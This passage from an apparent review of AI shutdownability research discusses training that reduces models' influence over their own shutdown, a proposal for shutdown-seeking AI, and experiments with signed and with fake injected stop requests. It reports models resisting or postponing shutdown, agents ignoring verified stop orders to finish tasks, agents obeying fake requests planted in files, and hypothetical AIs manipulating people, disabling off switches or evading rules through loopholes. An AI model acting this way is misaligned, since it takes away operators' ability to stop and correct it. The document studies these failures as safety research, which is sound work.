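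Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested the proposal in small grid worlds in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025). Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended it to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). The training lowers an agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length. The researchers then gave the models an unfamiliar test in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. Their post on the work gives the results.

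| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Of the first two rows, only the second looks like a cure. A model that influences its own shutdown with probability 0.3 would do so often in ordinary use, even if another choice is always more likely.

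Cullen and colleagues also trained game-playing agents that scored 11 or 18 percent higher on usefulness, depending on the algorithm, than agents with ordinary training. That doesn't answer Thorstad's complaint. Their measure compares an agent with the best it could have done in the time it had, so it leaves out coins the agent missed because its game ended early. The measure also doesn't detect literal obedience. If coins were a poor measure of what people wanted, a more "useful" agent would only be better at collecting coins.

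### An AI that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. To get work out of it, people could, for example, lock the shutdown button in a safe and open the safe once the AI has done enough useful tasks. The safe would also help people detect a dangerous AI. If the AI learned to hack, the easiest use of that skill would be to open the safe and switch itself off, alerting people to the danger.

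Giving an AI the goal of being shut down would remove the usual incentive to resist shutdown, but Soares and colleagues had worried that such an AI would manipulate people into pressing the button. An AI that is supposed to draw cute animals might draw disturbing pictures until someone turns it off. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people could then improve the setup and try again. They could also shut the AI down slowly, first cutting its computing power until it can't speed up the process, so that misbehaving would get it shut down later than doing its work would. Their answer is convincing for disturbing pictures, but less so for an AI whose quickest way to alarm people is to do something irreversible.

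Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that training could also teach the AI to value pressing the button instead of being off, and that it might then disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Such an AI would be taking its reward literally and also defeating the off switch. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that the AI might resist attempts to change its goal, so people could stop it but might not be able to correct it.

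Goldstein and Robinson's proposal to give AI the goal of being shut down could make literal obedience worse. An AI that works only to be shut down has no interest in the work itself, so it has a strong reason to do the least that will satisfy whoever can shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to specify than human flourishing, and they are probably right. But people still have to specify the tasks the AI must complete before they shut it down, and they can make the same mistakes in specifying those tasks as they would with any other AI.

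### Stop requests that an agent can check

Current agents need a way to tell whether a request to stop comes from their operator. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests at different points in recorded coding sessions and observed how seven models continued. In the main tests, the instructions named a trusted operator and offered a tool that checked the request's digital signature. In other tests, the request was unsigned plain text, and the models had no trusted operator or way to verify it.

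The researchers also hid fake requests in files and data that the agents had to read for their tasks. An agent that stopped in response to one of these was obeying an unauthorized source.

| Model | Kept working, with signature check | Kept working, without it | Stopped for a hidden fake request, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
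| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These results cover one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2. "Kept working" includes asking to postpone the shutdown or refusing it. The models were responding to recordings, so none could disable a real off switch. Ignoring a request is also milder than the sabotage in Palisade's experiment.

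Six of the seven models were less likely to keep working, some of them far less likely, when the instructions named a trusted operator and offered the signature check. The coding tasks were the same in both conditions, so the improvement didn't require a better description of the work.

Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models most willing to stop for a genuine request without a signature check, and they were also the easiest to fool with fake requests. Stopping for any text that looks like an order is a form of excessive obedience, so developers who trained agents only to stop promptly could reduce resistance to shutdown but make excessive obedience more common.

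Some models kept working after the check had confirmed that a request was genuine. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61 percent of the failures to stop came after confirmation. Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown and still asked to postpone it, because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In another case, Kimi was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and told to stop, but it decided to hurry and apply its fix first. It misunderstood the order to stop as a deadline, which is not a literal reading.

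A separate model sorted the reasons that agents gave. In 12 to 26 percent of failures, depending on the tasks, the agent stated that the task took priority. This fits a learned drive to finish work, though on one set of tasks the agents gave no reason for more than half of the failures.

### Smaller tasks and forbidden actions

Another approach limits how much a system tries to do. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. If asked to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops. It also avoids unnecessary side effects and asks its users when an order is unclear.

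A system that asks questions makes fewer literal misreadings. Limiting its task prevents a misreading from growing into a catastrophe and gives the system little reason to collect resources. But even a small task can give it a reason to resist shutdown, as o3's short list of easy maths problems seems to have done. A system can also take a small, finite task too literally, as the assistant buying milk did.

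The limits themselves need specifying. In the comments on the entry, a defender of the approach concedes that a naive order to minimize impact could lead an AI to rearrange the whole universe to keep "impact" as low as possible. Christiano objects that if people have to supply every medium-term decision, the system will be at a huge disadvantage against AI that predicts what they would have decided. The defender replies that an AI can make a burrito with few side effects without predicting everything people would think about burrito-making machines, so the limited system may be much easier to build safely.

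Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AI systems to pursue long-term results, and so looks for safety in how those systems choose actions. An agent that cares about outcomes might tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, while an agent with a rule against lying would refuse because the present action is a lie. Carlsmith wants AI to treat instructions like that rule, checking whether each action follows them rather than trying to follow as many as possible over its lifetime. Such a system would obey an order to shut down, even though it couldn't obey any orders afterwards.

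This rule could prevent escape without requiring the system to share people's deepest values, so Carlsmith thinks even fairly alien motives might be safe enough. Carlsmith would also limit what the system can do, so that going rogue is difficult as well as forbidden. Even so, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with alien motives to turn down chances to seize power.

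The rule doesn't determine how the system interprets its instructions. An assistant could check whether buying back its own milk follows the instructions and conclude that it does. Rules against dangerous actions have the same problem, which Carlsmith discusses as "nearest unblocked neighbor". If developers make an AI unwilling to lie, but it still has a goal that requires power, it may look for a way to gain power that doesn't quite count as lying. Forbidding more actions leaves it looking for the next gap. An AI that escaped control this way would have obeyed every safety rule literally, so teaching it to respect the purpose of those rules would reduce both failures.
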